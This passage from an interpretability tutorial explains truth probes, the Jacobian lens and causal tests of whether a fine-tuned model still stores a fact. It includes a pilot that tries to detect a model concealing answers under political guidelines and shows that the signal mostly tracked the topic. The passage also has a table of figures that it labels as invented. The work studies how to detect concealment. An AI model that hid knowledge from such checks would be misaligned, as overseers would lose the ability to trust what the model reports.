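Probes take little compute, but it is hard to know what they have learned. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that truth probes can fail on negated sentences, which suggests that they detect something that only correlates with truth in their training data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that simple factual probes often detect a topic, such as geography, instead. In the Sydney example, such a probe might give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score because Sydney and Australia are closely associated. The paper's remedy is to train on a mixture of statements about cities, counterfactual statements and translations from Spanish. The researcher could also check how the probe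 scores "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia".

A broader training set may not solve every problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have several truth directions, some that apply across subjects and others that apply only within one. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that a commonly used direction was better at separating answers from other text than at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

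A low score does not prove that the truth is gone either, because a probe trained only on truthful answers may follow the model's answer instead, as some of Mallen and colleagues' probes did in the later layers. On two-choice questions that the model always gets wrong, the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the model's answer must add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.1 on the truth scores 0.9 on the model's answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail this way while another linear readout still recovers the truth. The solution is to add training questions on which the truth and the model's answer differ.

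### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the same code as the last one. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, tries to correct for this. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company announced in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream there affects the final residual stream at the same and later tokens. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix

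J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

The lens decodes an activation h(ℓ) by multiplying it by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual normalisation and output matrix. This gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose the final vector has two numbers, support for Canberra followed by support for Sydney, and the later layers swap them. An early activation of (0, 3) then becomes (3, 0), which means Canberra. The logit lens decodes the early activation as Sydney because it skips the swap, while the Jacobian lens applies the swap through J(ℓ) before decoding and gets Canberra.

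The directions the lens finds affect what a model says. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the lens direction for the model's choice with the direction for another item, the new item was among the five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59 percent of trials and swapping the remainder worked in 5 percent, although the first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

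The lens therefore leaves out most of the representation, so the model could still store the fact even if "Canberra" is missing from the list. The lens also shows only concepts that fit in a single token. It doesn't show how they connect, so "Canberra" and "capital" could both appear even if the model doesn't treat Canberra as the capital.

Independent results are mixed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects false positives. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These are small, old models, so the result may not apply to larger ones. *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for several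 models, but a researcher should check that a lens works on the model being studied before relying on it.

### A lens that mostly detected the topic

A pilot experiment from August 2026 shows how easily such a tool can give misleading results. It tested whether a version of the Jacobian lens could detect when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B conceals something to comply with political guidelines. The experiment covered only that model, with one random seed per condition.

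They wrote 95 prompts likely to trigger such answers and paired each with a similar harmless one. For example, they paired "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" with the same question about Iceland. They then measured how strongly certain words appeared in the lens when the model's answer left them out. For proper nouns, this measure separated the two sets of prompts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the logit lens, so it appears to detect concealment very well.

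But the score fell to 0.55 when they included other kinds of words. Prompts about China that were unrelated to the guidelines produced 89 percent of the signal, so the lens was mainly detecting that the question concerned China. Comparing the Taiwan question with the Iceland question could not reveal this, because the two differed in subject as well as in whether the model had anything to conceal. Anthropic's researchers had seen a related effect, in which mentioning a concept made it appear in the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it.

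The researchers fine-tuned the model on 17,439 answers that followed the guidelines, expecting the signal to fall if the model came to believe them. Compliant answers rose from 68 to 93.5 percent, but the signal also rose, to 130 percent of its original level for relevant words and 115 percent for unrelated ones. Because the signal rose even for unrelated words and the experiment used a single seed, the increase is not good evidence that the model still believed something else.

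For the Sydney model, the equivalent mistake would be to see "Canberra" in the lens and conclude that the model still stores the right answer. The researcher should also ask questions about Australia to which Canberra is irrelevant, such as which animal appears on the one-dollar coin. If "Canberra" is just as prominent there, its presence in the lens reflects an association with Australia. The researcher should run the Toronto model on the same questions too, to see what the lens shows when fine-tuning hasn't targeted the fact about Canberra.

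### Causal tests of memory

Causal tests provide better evidence because they check whether a model can use the information. Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score does this by copying activations out of the changed model and using a model that never learned the fact as a reference. For a well-known fact such as Australia's capital, no comparable reference model exists. Researchers can instead try the procedure on an invented country, teaching one model its capital and then overwriting that fact, while never teaching the original capital to the reference model.

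Retraining is another test, and it needs no donor. The researcher trains the Sydney model briefly on the true capitals of other countries, leaves Australia out, and asks about Australia again. If "Canberra" returns, the model must have kept it, since the new examples don't contain it. Asking about the invented country after the same retraining shows how often a model gives the right capital by chance. If "Canberra" doesn't return, fine-tuning may have overwritten the fact, or the new association with Sydney may be stronger.

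### Four invented results for the Sydney model

The figures below are invented to show how the steps work together. In this example, the Canberra model gets about 5 percent of questions wrong, both on other capitals and on unrelated topics, and each group contains 100 questions. "Shared direction" means the average difference taken from the Toronto model.

| Invented results (percent) | Broad filter | Topic-wide habit | Changed fact | Mixed |
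|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" on reworded questions | 96 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Implications that fit Sydney | 14 | 11 | 88 | 41 |
| Wrong capitals for other countries | 72 | 69 | 5 | 24 |
| Wrong answers to unrelated questions | 58 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| "Sydney" after removing the shared direction | 20 | 25 | 97 | 94 |
| Wrong capitals for other countries after removing it | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| "Sydney" with base earlier layers and fine-tuned last fifth | 93 | 6 | 90 | 35 |
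| "Sydney" with fine-tuned earlier layers and base last fifth | 5 | 95 | 8 | 52 |
| "Canberra" after retraining on other capitals | 91 | 90 | 12 | 38 |

The broad filter matches the strong form of the filter view because the model gives wrong answers on many subjects, the last fifth of the layers produces "Sydney" on its own, and the old answer returns after retraining.

In the topic-wide habit, the model gives wrong answers only about capitals, and the change is in the earlier layers. The model has still learned an output filter, because it kept "Canberra" and gives wrong capitals for many countries. Searching only the layers near the output would miss this filter.

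The changed fact and the broad filter both depend on the last fifth of the layers. They differ in that, with the changed fact, the model places parliament in Sydney and gets other capitals right. The low figure for "Canberra" shows that this retraining did not bring the old fact back, but the model may still have it.

A researcher would probably find something closer to the mixed profile. The model gets 24 percent of other capitals wrong, compared with 5 percent for the control, so it has learned some habit that extends beyond Australia. Removing the shared direction nearly eliminates those errors but leaves "Sydney" at 94 percent, so the habit and the answer about Australia are at least partly separate. Slocum and colleagues found a similar combination in a model that learned both a usable false fact and a tendency to mention it.

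Patching either part of the network alone produces "Sydney" less reliably than patching both, so the change involves both parts. If the invented-country test gives a chance rate well below 38 percent, the model has also kept some access to "Canberra".

The 41 percent on implications is the hardest figure to interpret because different patterns of answers could produce it. The model might always place parliament in Sydney but never use the new capital when planning a visit to an embassy, or its answer to the same question might change between attempts. To distinguish these cases, the researcher would need to repeat each question many times and report the results for each one separately. If the answers are consistent within each kind of question, the model has learned a fact that it can use only in some settings, and training on more varied documents might extend it to others. If the answers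 change between attempts, the old and new answers are probably still competing.
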